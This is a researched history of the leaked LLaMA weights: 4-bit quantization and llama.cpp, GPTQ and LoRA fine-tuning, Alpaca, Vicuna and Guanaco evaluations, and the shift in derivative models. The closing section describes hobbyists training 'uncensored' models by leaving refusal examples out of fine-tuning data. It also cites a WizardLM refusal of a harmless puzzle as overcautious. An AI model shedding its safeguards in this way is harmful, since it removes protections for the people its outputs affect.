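The 65B model that Biderman mentioned filled two of Nvidia's largest data-centre cards at the precision Meta used, and Willison (2026) recalled that Meta's code required Nvidia hardware. By 13 March people had the 7B model running on a laptop, a phone and a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer the size of a bank card. A hobbyists' guide listed two gaming cards as enough for the 65B model. Programmers had shrunk the models by storing each parameter in about a quarter of the space, without removing any, and had rewritten Meta's code to run on ordinary processors.

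### How much memory a model needs

LLaMA uses all its weights for every token it produces, so the computer has to keep them where its processor can reach them quickly. For a graphics card, that means the card's own memory. A program running on the computer's ordinary processor, the CPU, can use main memory, which is slower but much cheaper. The size of the weights in gigabytes is the number of parameters in billions, times the bits per parameter (Meta used 16), divided by eight. The last column below is for the 4-bit format described in the next section, which needs slightly more than four bits per parameter.

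| Model | Parameters (billions) | 16 bits (GB) | 8 bits (GB) | 4 bits (GB) | 4.5 bits (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 | 26.0 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 16.3 | 18.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 130.4 | 65.2 | 32.6 | 36.7 |

The best gaming cards of the time, such as Nvidia's RTX 3090, had 24 GB of memory. One card could hold LLaMA-7B at 16 bits per weight, but LLaMA-13B was slightly too big. The 13B model fitted at 8 bits, and the 33B model fitted at 4 bits. The 65B model needed two cards even at 4 bits.

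Besides the weights, the program keeps intermediate results in memory for each token of the conversation so that it does not have to compute them again. For LLaMA-7B these take about half a megabyte per token, or a gigabyte at the model's limit of 2,048 tokens. This is partly why *LLaMA Int8 4bit ChatBot Guide v2* (cedrickchee, 2023) recommended a graphics card with at least 6 GB of memory for a 3.5 GB model file.

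### Storing a weight in four bits

Quantization means storing weights with fewer bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program has to round. It divides each weight by a number called the scale, rounds the result to a whole number between −8 and 7, and stores that. To use the weight, it multiplies the stored number by the scale. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.034 is stored as 3 and restored as 0.03.

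llama.cpp, the program that most home users came to rely on, divides each matrix of weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block its own scale. A single scale for the whole matrix would have to be large enough for the largest weight. One weight of 0.7 would force a scale of about 0.1, at which 0.034 rounds to zero. With blocks, an unusually large weight reduces the precision of only the 31 others in its block. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) sets out the arithmetic of this format, which llama.cpp calls Q4_0.

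The scales take up space too. A block has 32 × 4 = 128 bits of weights and a 16-bit scale, which makes 144 bits, or 4.5 per weight. LLaMA-7B then takes 6.7 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 3.8 GB, instead of 13.4 GB. The earliest files were slightly bigger. Justine (2023), a llama.cpp volunteer, published a listing that shows 3.9 gigabytes for the 7B model and 38 for the 65B. These are the gigabytes that operating systems use, which are about 7% larger than ordinary ones. Both sizes work out to about five bits per weight, which is what 32-bit scales would give.

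Smaller blocks make the rounding more accurate but need more scales. Adding one bit to every weight takes more space, but it halves the gap between neighbouring values and so cuts the average squared error to about a quarter.

The simplest method is to round each weight to the nearest available value. Four months before LLaMA came out, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) published a more accurate method in *GPTQ*. They reasoned that errors in individual weights matter only through their effect on what a layer of the network computes. If W is the layer's matrix of weights and X a sample of its inputs, the layer computes WX, so GPTQ looks for quantized weights Ŵ that minimize the squared difference between WX and ŴX. It rounds the matrix one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the unrounded ones to cancel as much of the new error as possible. The sample can be small. Frantar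 and colleagues used 128 passages of web text, and quantized a model of 175 billion parameters in about four hours on a single A100.

### How much accuracy the models lost

Researchers usually measure the damage by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 6 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones, so lower is better. The programmer qwopqwop200 (2023) adapted GPTQ to the leaked models in *GPTQ-for-LLaMA* and published these results on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

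| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, GPTQ | 4 bits, plain rounding | 3 bits, plain rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 5.85 | 6.29 | 25.54 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.53 | 11.40 |
| LLaMA-33B | 4.10 | 4.23 | 4.54 | 14.89 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.53 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 10.59 |

Four bits raised perplexity by 9 to 11% with plain rounding and by 2 to 3% with GPTQ in groups of 128 weights. Three bits with plain rounding ruined the models. The plain rounding used one scale for each matrix row of thousands of weights, so llama.cpp's blocks of 32 should lose less than the table suggests. An earlier copy of the same page, *GPTQ-for-LLaMa*, from 11 March 2023, also gives a perplexity of 30,749 for LLaMA-7B at two bits, which is about what random guessing would score with LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

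For home users with a fixed amount of memory, the largest model that fitted at 4 bits was a better choice than a smaller one at 16 bits. LLaMA-13B at 4 bits had a lower perplexity than LLaMA-7B at 16 bits and took about half the memory. The same was true of the 33B model against the 13B, and of the 65B against the 33B.

The guide that cedrickchee posted said that 4-bit GPTQ did not reduce quality at all. This was wrong for the small models that most readers could run. On 11 March the published perplexity for LLaMA-7B under GPTQ was 6.79, which was 20% above the original and worse than plain rounding. Later versions of the code lowered it. The guide's claim probably came from the GPTQ paper, where the largest OPT model lost almost nothing. Frantar and colleagues had found that larger models generally suffer less from quantization, and qwopqwop200 repeated this on the project's page. But the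 LLaMA results don't show this trend. GPTQ raised perplexity by 3.0% for the smallest model and 3.4% for the largest.

Perplexity is only a rough guide to how well a model does useful work. Kurt tested Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model, on five exams covering mathematics, general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and following instructions. The average score fell from 69.5 at 16 bits to 68.0 in Q4_0. It was 69.2 in Q4_K_M, a newer 4-bit format with a more elaborate system of scales that takes about 4.9 bits per weight. Heavy compression lowered scores most on school mathematics problems, from 77.6 at 16 bits to 68.3 in the smallest 3-bit format, with Q4_0 scoring 75.7. One 5-bit format had a higher average than the original model, so differences of half a point are probably noise.

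The loss also depends on the model. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) compared the two 4-bit formats on three models and found that Q4_0 raised perplexity by 3.2% to 14.9%, and Q4_K_M by 1.9% to 4.8%. A downloaded "4-bit" model may therefore be almost as good as the original or noticeably worse.

### Why smaller files also run faster

To produce a token, the processor has to read every weight from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. Processors can do that arithmetic faster than memory can supply the weights, so the most tokens a computer can produce per second is roughly its memory bandwidth (how much data it can read per second) divided by the size of the model.

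Apple's basic M2 laptop from 2022 reads about 100 GB a second from memory, which limits the 4-bit version of LLaMA-7B, at 3.8 GB, to about 26 tokens a second. That is faster than most people read. At 16 bits, the limit would be seven or eight tokens a second. An RTX 3090 reads 936 GB a second, so its limit for the 4-bit model is nearly 250 tokens a second.

Frantar and colleagues measured the effect of storing OPT-175B's weights in 3 bits instead of 16, which cuts the data by a factor of 5.3. On Nvidia's A6000 cards, the time per token fell from 589 milliseconds to 130, a 4.5-fold speedup. On A100s, the speedup was 3.25-fold. These gains came entirely from reading less data. The processor did slightly more work, because it had to convert each weight back before using it.

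Programs often run much slower than memory speed allows. Kurt ran Llama-3.1-8B on the CPUs of a 96-core server and got 2.8 tokens a second at 16 bits and 4.4 in Q4_0, although the Q4_0 file was 71% smaller. At 16 bits the program read about 45 GB a second, a small fraction of what such a server's memory can supply, so something other than memory must have been slowing it down.

The rule also applies only to generating an answer. When the program processes a user's prompt, it can handle many tokens together and use each weight many times after fetching it once, so computing power matters more. In Kurt's tests, three of the 13 quantized formats processed prompts faster than the 16-bit model, and the other ten were slower. A home computer without a good graphics card may therefore generate replies at a comfortable speed but take a long time to process a long document.

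### The first two weeks

Some people were running language models at home before the leak. KoboldAI, a program used mostly for writing fiction, and text-generation-webui, which provides a chat page in the browser, ran older open models on graphics cards. Their users adapted them to LLaMA within days. qwopqwop200 created the GPTQ-for-LLaMA repository on 6 March, and text-generation-webui's documentation, *GPTQ models (4 bit mode)*, credits it as the original adaptation of GPTQ for these models. By 9 March the guide had instructions for running 4-bit LLaMA on cards with as little as 6 GB of memory.

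qwopqwop200 did all these tests on one RTX 3090. LLaMA-33B fitted on it at 4 bits, with a few gigabytes to spare. LLaMA-65B did not, but the program could keep part of the model in main memory and move it to the card when needed. It then took about four seconds per token.

Quantizing a model took a bigger machine than running it. It required 42 GB of main memory for the 13B model and more than 64 GB for the 33B. But only one person had to do it, because others could copy the result. By 12 March the guide listed four torrents: Meta's original files, two versions converted for other software, and a set already quantized to 4 bits. A person with an ordinary gaming computer could download the 4-bit set and skip the quantizing.

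Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, made LLaMA run without a graphics card. He had already written whisper.cpp, which runs OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on ordinary computers, and GGML, the library that does its arithmetic. On the evening of Friday 10 March he published llama.cpp, a version of Meta's inference code in plain C and C++ that needed no other software libraries. Gerganov (2023) wrote in *llama.cpp* that the main goal was to run the model at 4 bits on a MacBook. He added that he had "hacked" it in an evening, had tested only the 7B model and had "no idea if it works correctly".

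At first the quantized models ran only on Macs with Apple's own processors, according to an early copy of the project's front page, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*. These Macs suited the job because their main memory is unusually fast for a laptop. Support for Intel and AMD processors soon followed.

In *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models*, the programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2023) described running the 7B model on his laptop one night and the 13B model the next morning. He had expected to wait a few more years to run a GPT-3-class model on a computer he owned. His MacBook had 64 GB of memory, but the files took only about 4 GB and 8 GB, so a much cheaper one would have been enough. He also said he had not seen a good comparison between the 4-bit models and the originals, which were the versions Meta claimed had matched GPT-3.

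On Sunday 12 March, Artem Andreenko reported that the 7B model ran on a Raspberry Pi 4 with 4 GB of memory, at about ten seconds per token. On Monday, Anish Thite got it running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. At those speeds, a 50-word answer takes about 11 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and half an hour on the phone. The Raspberry Pi was probably so slow because the weights did not quite fit in its memory and it had to keep fetching some of them from storage. Both were too slow to be practical, but they showed that llama.cpp could run on very modest hardware. The same weekend, a developer called cocktailpeanut released Dalai, which let people install LLaMA with a single command.

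### From a weekend project to standard software

llama.cpp was still slow to start because it copied the whole weights file into its own memory, while the operating system kept a second copy in its cache of recently used files in spare memory. In late March, Justine and other volunteers changed the program to use memory mapping, which operating systems use to load ordinary software. The program treats the file as if it were already in memory, and the operating system supplies each part from the cache, or from disk if it is not there.

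Justine reported that models loaded 100 times faster and needed half as much memory. The speedup can apply only when the file is still in the cache from an earlier run, since the computer has to read it from disk the first time. The memory saving mattered more, because a PC with 32 GB could now comfortably run the 30B model, whose file took up 20 GB.

Memory-mapping the larger models required a new file format. Meta had divided the 65B model into eight files and split individual matrices across them, so the volunteers wrote a converter that put the matrices back together. They also wrote a tool for people who had deleted Meta's original files to save disk space and had only copies in llama.cpp's old format. The first memory-mapping code added to llama.cpp came from a contributor known as Slaren, one of the "anonymous people from 4chan" whom Justine credited with a landmark technical achievement.

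Changes like this made users' existing files obsolete, and developers were also adding support for models other than LLaMA. In August 2023 the project introduced GGUF, a format that stores the weights in one file with everything else a program needs to run them, such as the vocabulary and the maximum text length. Developers could extend it more easily without breaking older files, and people could share a quantized model as a single download. GGUF has become the standard format for running quantized models at home.

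Other developers then built programs on top of llama.cpp that were easier to use. Ollama, first released in July 2023, downloads a model and starts it with one typed command. LM Studio does much the same through a desktop window. Users of either program no longer had to understand quantization, convert files or compile code, all of which the first LLaMA users had to do themselves or have done for them.

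### What depended on the leaked files

Most of the technical ideas did not depend on the leak. Meta had published the architecture and its inference code on the first day, which was enough for Gerganov to work out what his program had to compute. Frantar and colleagues had developed GPTQ on OPT and BLOOM. Whisper.cpp, KoboldAI and text-generation-webui were older than LLaMA. A developer needed the weights to test a program or measure its perplexity, but one copy obtained by applying to Meta would have been enough.

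Home use on this scale depended on the leak. The guide sent its readers to torrents, though Justine told new users to request access from Meta. About a month after its release, llama.cpp had 19,000 stars on GitHub, which are roughly bookmarks, while The New York Times counted 4,000 researchers with approved access. The two figures are not directly comparable, since many people who star a project never run it, but an audience of that size must have included many people without Meta's permission.

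These people also did much of the work by reporting faults, trying the program on unusual hardware and writing parts of it. Some, like Slaren, were anonymous. Without the leak, llama.cpp might well have existed in much the same form that first weekend, but far fewer people would have been able to use it or had a reason to improve it. Because they were all working with the same leaked models, a faster loader or a better 4-bit format helped everyone at once.

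### Home computers in 2026

In llama.cpp's first days, its front page warned that the project was for educational purposes and was "not going to be maintained properly". By 2026, Trendshift's *ggml-org/llama.cpp* listed 1,742 contributors and 135,200 stars. Gerganov had formed a company, ggml.ai, and on 20 February 2026 it joined Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that had relayed Meta's takedown request three years earlier. Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) promises long-term resources and says that Gerganov's team will keep working on llama.cpp full-time and make the technical decisions. Some users replied that they had seen companies take over open-source projects before, with bad results. The project has since launched *llama.app*, a website with a one-line installer, and released version 1.1 in November.

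Nobody knows how many people run models at home. Open Source For You's *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools* (2026) reported that 8.9 million developers used Ollama in July, twice as many as in January. But Ollama now also runs models for customers on its own servers, and some developers use it on rented machines or at work. The figure also leaves out people who use llama.cpp directly or through LM Studio.

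The models have improved more than the compression. In Kurt's tests, Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, scored 63.5% on MMLU at 16 bits and 62.4% in Q4_K_M, where it takes up 4.9 GB. LLaMA-65B had scored 63.4% and took up 130 GB. The memory needed for roughly that score therefore fell about 26-fold. Quantization accounts for a factor of a little over three, and the rest came from training a model with an eighth as many parameters to do about as well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, because Kurt tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to follow instructions, and such fine-tuning had also raised LLaMA-65B's score.

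A 24 GB gaming card could hold LLaMA-33B at 4 bits in March 2023. The same card can hold Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models llama.app suggests, which takes about 16.5 GB at 4.9 bits per weight. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, has 21 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion per token. The computer still has to store all the parameters, but it reads far fewer for each token, so the model can run at a good speed even with fairly slow memory.

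The largest open-weight models remain too large for most home computers, since a trillion parameters take about 560 GB even at 4.5 bits each. Smaller models also have trouble as coding agents, which work through a programming task in many steps with little supervision. Gerganov attributed this trouble to the long chain of software, written by different developers, between the user's typed request and the final result. What a user sees, he wrote in an explanation that Willison reposted in March 2026, is very probably "still broken in some subtle way" somewhere along that chain.

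## Models fine-tuned from LLaMA (March to July 2023)

In mid-March 2023, the models that people ran at home could only continue text. On 13 March, a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that followed instructions and had cost less than $600 to make. Willison had been wondering how hard and expensive this would be, and wrote that Stanford had answered his question. Over the next four months, before Meta released Llama 2, researchers and hobbyists made many more such models, and some said theirs nearly matched ChatGPT.

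### Alpaca

To turn a base model into an assistant, a developer needs thousands of instructions with good answers, which take people a long time to write. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write them instead. The model was shown examples from a set of 175 instructions and answers written by people, then asked for more. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500 in OpenAI's fees.

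The group then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on these examples until the most likely continuation of an instruction was an answer to it. This took three hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours, and cost less than $100. Meta had used about 82,000 GPU-hours to train the original LLaMA-7B, some 3,400 times as many.

Five of the students who built Alpaca compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised them, but it is weak evidence that the models were equally good. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. The test set came from the researchers who had invented this way of generating training data, and it consisted largely of everyday requests, such as writing an email, which a model can handle without much knowledge. Taori and colleagues also noticed that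 Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

Stanford let the public try Alpaca on a website, with a filter for harmful content and a hidden statistical watermark in the model's answers. The group later took the site down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and said it had mostly served its purpose of sharing the research. The training data and recipe stayed public, so anyone with LLaMA-7B and $100 could make another Alpaca without the filter. Taori and colleagues had acknowledged this from the start. They argued that the main risk came from revealing how simple the recipe was, and that releasing the data and code added little to that risk.

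Alpaca's developers allowed only academic use because Meta's licence for LLaMA prohibited commercial use, OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures.

### Vicuna

LMSYS, a group of students and professors from five universities, including Berkeley and Stanford, released *Vicuna* (2023) on 30 March. They fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. These conversations were longer than Stanford's examples and included follow-up questions. The group also did not have to query OpenAI's models itself, though it told users to respect OpenAI's terms.

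LMSYS increased the model's maximum context length from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048 and trained the model to predict only the chatbot's side of each conversation. The 13B version cost about $300 to train and the 7B version about $140. LMSYS kept costs down by renting spare cloud computers, which are cheap because the provider can take them back at any time.

LMSYS evaluated Vicuna using GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. GPT-4 wrote 80 questions in eight categories, then compared answers from different chatbots in pairs and scored each answer out of ten. Vicuna-13B scored 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS put "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the title of its announcement, and the asterisk led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

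That percentage makes the two models look closer than they were. GPT-4 gave the original LLaMA-13B an average of 6.4 out of ten, although a base model often fails to answer the question. On such a generous scale, the gap between Vicuna's 8.0 and ChatGPT's 8.7 is fairly large. Scores also depended on the other answer in the pair, and Vicuna averaged 8.8 when paired with Alpaca-13B. Win counts are easier to interpret, and GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer to Vicuna's on 55% of the questions. LMSYS also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code, two of Vicuna's weak points.

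### Fine-tuning on a single graphics card

Most people still could not train a model like Alpaca or Vicuna on a home computer, because full fine-tuning changes every weight and needs far more memory than running the model. For each weight, the program also stores a gradient, which it uses to calculate how to change the weight, and two running averages computed from past gradients. At common precisions this comes to 12 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for the gradient and eight for the averages. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B therefore takes about 80 GB and LLaMA-65B about 780 GB, plus working space.

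In 2021, Hu, Shen and colleagues, in *LoRA*, had published a much cheaper method. They guessed that adapting a model to a new task requires only a fairly simple change to each weight matrix, which far fewer numbers can describe. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W' = W + BA

If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, B has 4096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4096 columns. Their product is the same size as W. The developer chooses r, which is called the rank. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. The change to the weight in row i and column j is then the i-th number in B times the j-th number in A. At rank 8, the change to each weight is the sum of eight such products.

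*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. For this matrix at rank 8, that is 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, compared with about 16.8 million in W itself. LLaMA-7B has several matrices of this size in each of its 32 layers. Adapting two per layer, a common choice at the time, means training 4.2 million values, or 0.06% of the model, which fit in a file of about eight megabytes.

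B starts as all zeros, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. The program then changes only A and B, so it needs gradients and running averages only for them. Hu and colleagues found that this cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, users can either add BA to W permanently, so that the model runs as fast as the original, or keep a small file for each task and swap them.

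Applying LoRA to LLaMA took a day. On the evening of 14 March, *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), by the programmer Eric Wang, had code that reproduced Stanford's training within five hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

LoRA does not shrink the frozen weights, though, and those of LLaMA-65B take up 130 GB at 16 bits. In May, *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni et al., 2023) combined LoRA with 4-bit quantization. The frozen weights can be stored in 4 bits because training makes its small adjustments only to A and B, which stay at 16 bits.

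Dettmers and colleagues reduced memory use in three more ways. They designed NF4, a 4-bit format for weights that follow a bell curve. It puts more of its 16 values near zero, where most weights lie, whereas llama.cpp's first format spaces them evenly. They also quantized the scales, which saved about 3 GB on the 65B model, and let the program move some data to main memory when the card's memory was briefly full. With these changes, they could fine-tune LLaMA-65B in 24 hours on one professional card, using less than 48 GB. The 33B model took less than 12 hours on a 24 GB gaming card.

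The compression had almost no effect on accuracy. Across the four LLaMA sizes and two sets of training data, the fine-tuned models averaged 53.1% on MMLU with NF4 and 53.0% at 16 bits. Both figures are for LoRA, however, and Dettmers and colleagues compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning only on much smaller models, since full fine-tuning of the large ones required too many resources. They also found that on LLaMA-7B, adapting just two matrices per layer gave worse results than full fine-tuning, and that matching it required adapting all the main matrices.

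### Publishing only the difference from Meta's weights

A fully fine-tuned model is a slightly altered copy of the original, so publishing Vicuna would have distributed most of LLaMA, which Meta's licence did not allow. LMSYS instead subtracted each of LLaMA's weights from the corresponding weight in Vicuna and published the differences. Users who had LLaMA could add the differences to its weights to get Vicuna. Stanford did the same for Alpaca, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

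The file of differences is as large as the model, about 26 GB for Vicuna-13B, and useless without the original weights. A LoRA file also encodes differences from the original weights, but it is a few thousand times smaller.

Only people whom Meta had approved were supposed to be able to use these files, but the addition works equally well with weights from a torrent, and some developers did not hide this. One project built on Vicuna instructed readers to get LLaMA by the official route or from the internet. Alpaca-LoRA's code downloaded a copy of LLaMA that an account unconnected with Meta had uploaded to Hugging Face. University groups could therefore keep to their licence and still reach everyone who had the leaked files. The licence prohibited people who had done the addition from uploading the finished model, but no technical barrier prevented it.

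### How close the models came to ChatGPT

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, wrote a memo arguing that these models had overturned the company's business. He posted it internally in early April, according to Fortune (2023). Someone shared it anonymously on a public chat server, and on 4 May the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Patel and Ahmad said in an introductory note that they disagreed with the memo. The published version describes events up to 15 April, so either Sernau kept adding to it or Fortune's date is a little early.

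Sernau argued that Google was losing its moat, or lasting advantage over competitors, because LoRA had cut the price of improving a model to about $100, so almost anyone with an idea could try it. Improvements also add up, since one person can train a model to follow instructions and another can build on the result. He expected small models, improved cheaply and often, to overtake a giant model that its owner could seldom afford to retrain. He wrote that the best small models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was as good.

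He supported this with three comparisons, all based on which answer a judge liked better. The first was Vicuna's score from GPT-4, though he called the method suspect. In the second, people liked Koala, a Berkeley model, at least as much as ChatGPT in more than half of cases. In the third, a model from Open Assistant, a project that had collected conversations written by people, got 48.3% of preferences against ChatGPT's 51.7%.

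Later that month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether such judgements reflected ability. Several of them had built Koala, so the results counted against their own earlier work. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and the older GPT-2 on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from ShareGPT. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

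The same models did no better than plain LLaMA, and sometimes worse, on MMLU, on a programming test and on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, the scores were as follows.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers on all kinds of subjects | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

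Gudibande and colleagues attributed the contradiction to style, since raters who don't know a subject have little besides style to judge by. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 rated the tone authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's answers and 98% of the imitation's. In one example, the imitation explained a machine-learning method in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

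This contradicts the most important part of Sernau's argument, that small improvements keep adding up. Adding more ChatGPT data soon stopped raising the raters' scores and did not improve test results, but using a larger base model improved both. In this view, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in the original training, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to present that knowledge.

The experiment was limited to models of at most 13B parameters. Gudibande and colleagues trained them only on finished answers, whereas OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on feedback about which answers people preferred. Some of the test questions may also have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would exaggerate its lead.

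The QLoRA paper reported similar results at 65B. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on about 9,000 examples from Open Assistant and called the result Guanaco. GPT-4 gave the 65B version 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on Vicuna's 80 questions, with an uncertainty of 4.4 points. Its MMLU score was 62.2%, slightly below the 63.4% of LLaMA-65B without fine-tuning. Google's Flan collection was the best training data for MMLU, but the chatbot trained on it got only 48% of ChatGPT's score on Vicuna's questions.

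Dettmers and colleagues also found that GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first. Guanaco-65B scored 96.7% in one order and 101.9% in the other, a difference larger than the supposed gap between the models. Human raters were no more reliable. They ranked the 7B Guanaco above ChatGPT, by a margin that implies they would choose its answer about 63% of the time, while GPT-4 ranked the 7B model last of the eight chatbots. On a larger set of 953 requests, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT above every Guanaco model.

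Sernau was right about how cheap and fast the work had become, but the models were not as good as ChatGPT. They could write a presentable email or a plausible explanation, which was enough for many users, but they had about the same knowledge as the LLaMA models they were built on. His case is stronger for narrow tasks. The 13B model trained on short factual questions closed seven points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT on such questions.

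The imitations also produced less toxic text than plain LLaMA and refused some requests, because their training data included examples of ChatGPT doing the same. Other developers soon began making versions without the refusals.

A commenter on LessWrong's *Alpaca* thread quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as saying that people had not realised "what a big deal it is" that Stanford could build Alpaca so cheaply from another model's output. The later tests suggest that the danger to companies like OpenAI was smaller than he and Sernau feared. A competitor could copy a chatbot's manner for a few hundred dollars, but still needed an equally good base model to match its abilities.

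### Which projects depended on the leak

Sernau wrote that the burst of activity began with the leak and that much of it was "happening on top of the leaked model weights". But most of the models he praised came from universities, whose researchers could apply to Meta for the weights. The table lists the models discussed above for which the makers or Sernau gave a cost or training time.

| Model | Made by | Cost or time | Likely source of LLaMA |
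|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Stanford | under $600, including data | Meta |
| Alpaca-LoRA | Eric Wang | five hours on a gaming card | unofficial copy |
| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS | about $300 | Meta |
| Koala | Berkeley | about $100 | Meta |
| Guanaco-65B | University of Washington | 24 hours on a 48 GB card | Meta |

None of these groups needed the leak to do its research. The evidence is strongest for Alpaca. Taori and colleagues thanked Meta for the models and asked it for guidance on releasing their own weights, which they are unlikely to have done if they had used a stolen copy. LMSYS followed the terms of Meta's licence when it published Vicuna. For Koala and Guanaco, the last column is based only on their makers being academics, the kind of applicant Meta had in mind.

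People who copied and extended Alpaca and Vicuna often relied on the leaked weights. Alpaca-LoRA is the clearest case, and Sernau considered it more important than Alpaca's own weights because it let individuals do the training. He also pointed out that companies have to respect licences, while Meta could hardly prosecute thousands of individuals for personal use. Without the leak, Alpaca and Vicuna would probably have appeared at about the same time, but most hobbyists would not have had the LLaMA weights they needed to use the published weight differences.

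### Llama's share of new models since 2023

People make tools and training data for models that are widely fine-tuned, which gives others a reason to choose those models too. Sernau concluded that Meta was the "one clear winner" of the leak, since it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted new derivative models on Hugging Face by the base model that each uploader named, leaving out models with five or fewer downloads and files only repackaged for home use. Llama-based models made up 25% of new derivatives in November 2023, when the count begins. Their share peaked at 44% in August 2024, just after Meta released Llama 3.1, and had fallen to 11% by February 2026.

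The share of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The total Chinese share rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Alibaba releases Qwen in many sizes, including very small ones. Lambert and Brand trace its rise to Qwen 2.5, released in September 2024. The European share, most of it from the French company Mistral, fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%.

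These figures begin four months after Llama 2 came out, so they cannot show how dominant the leaked LLaMA was in spring 2023. They also depend on uploaders labelling their models correctly, and Lambert and Brand believe spam distorted the data for at least one month, June 2024.

A separate count from Hugging Face, which Constellation Research quoted in 2026, also shows Qwen far ahead, with 151,448 derivatives. That is 4.7 times Llama's total, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. The count covers all derivatives on the site, including those from Llama's best years, so it understates Llama's decline among new ones.

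Llama stopped being the default choice in 2025, but people kept using it. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* says that the year "saw the end of Llama", but Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026. That was roughly the same share as Google's Gemma models, even though Meta released very little in that time.

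## Versions trained not to refuse (from May 2023)

The chatbots that people built from LLaMA in spring 2023 refused some requests, but LLaMA itself would continue insulting text as readily as any other. Soon after the leak, Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used 4chan, set up the 13B model as a chatbot on the messaging service Discord. Users prompted it to produce hate speech, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, the hate speech came from a model whose weights were neither leaked nor altered.

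The chatbots had picked up their refusals from OpenAI's models. By May 2023 hobbyists were publishing uncensored models, derivatives trained to seldom refuse. Meta's weights had no safeguard to remove, so the makers of the first uncensored models just avoided copying ChatGPT's.

### WizardLM-Uncensored

Eric Hartford, a machine-learning engineer, made some of the best-known early models trained not to refuse. He started from WizardLM, which a Microsoft group in China had built by fine-tuning LLaMA. In *Uncensored Models*, he quotes one of WizardLM's training examples, in which a spy wants to hide the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of five quotations about success. The answer is a refusal to help with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". A better answer would have been that five quotations have too few last letters to spell the message.

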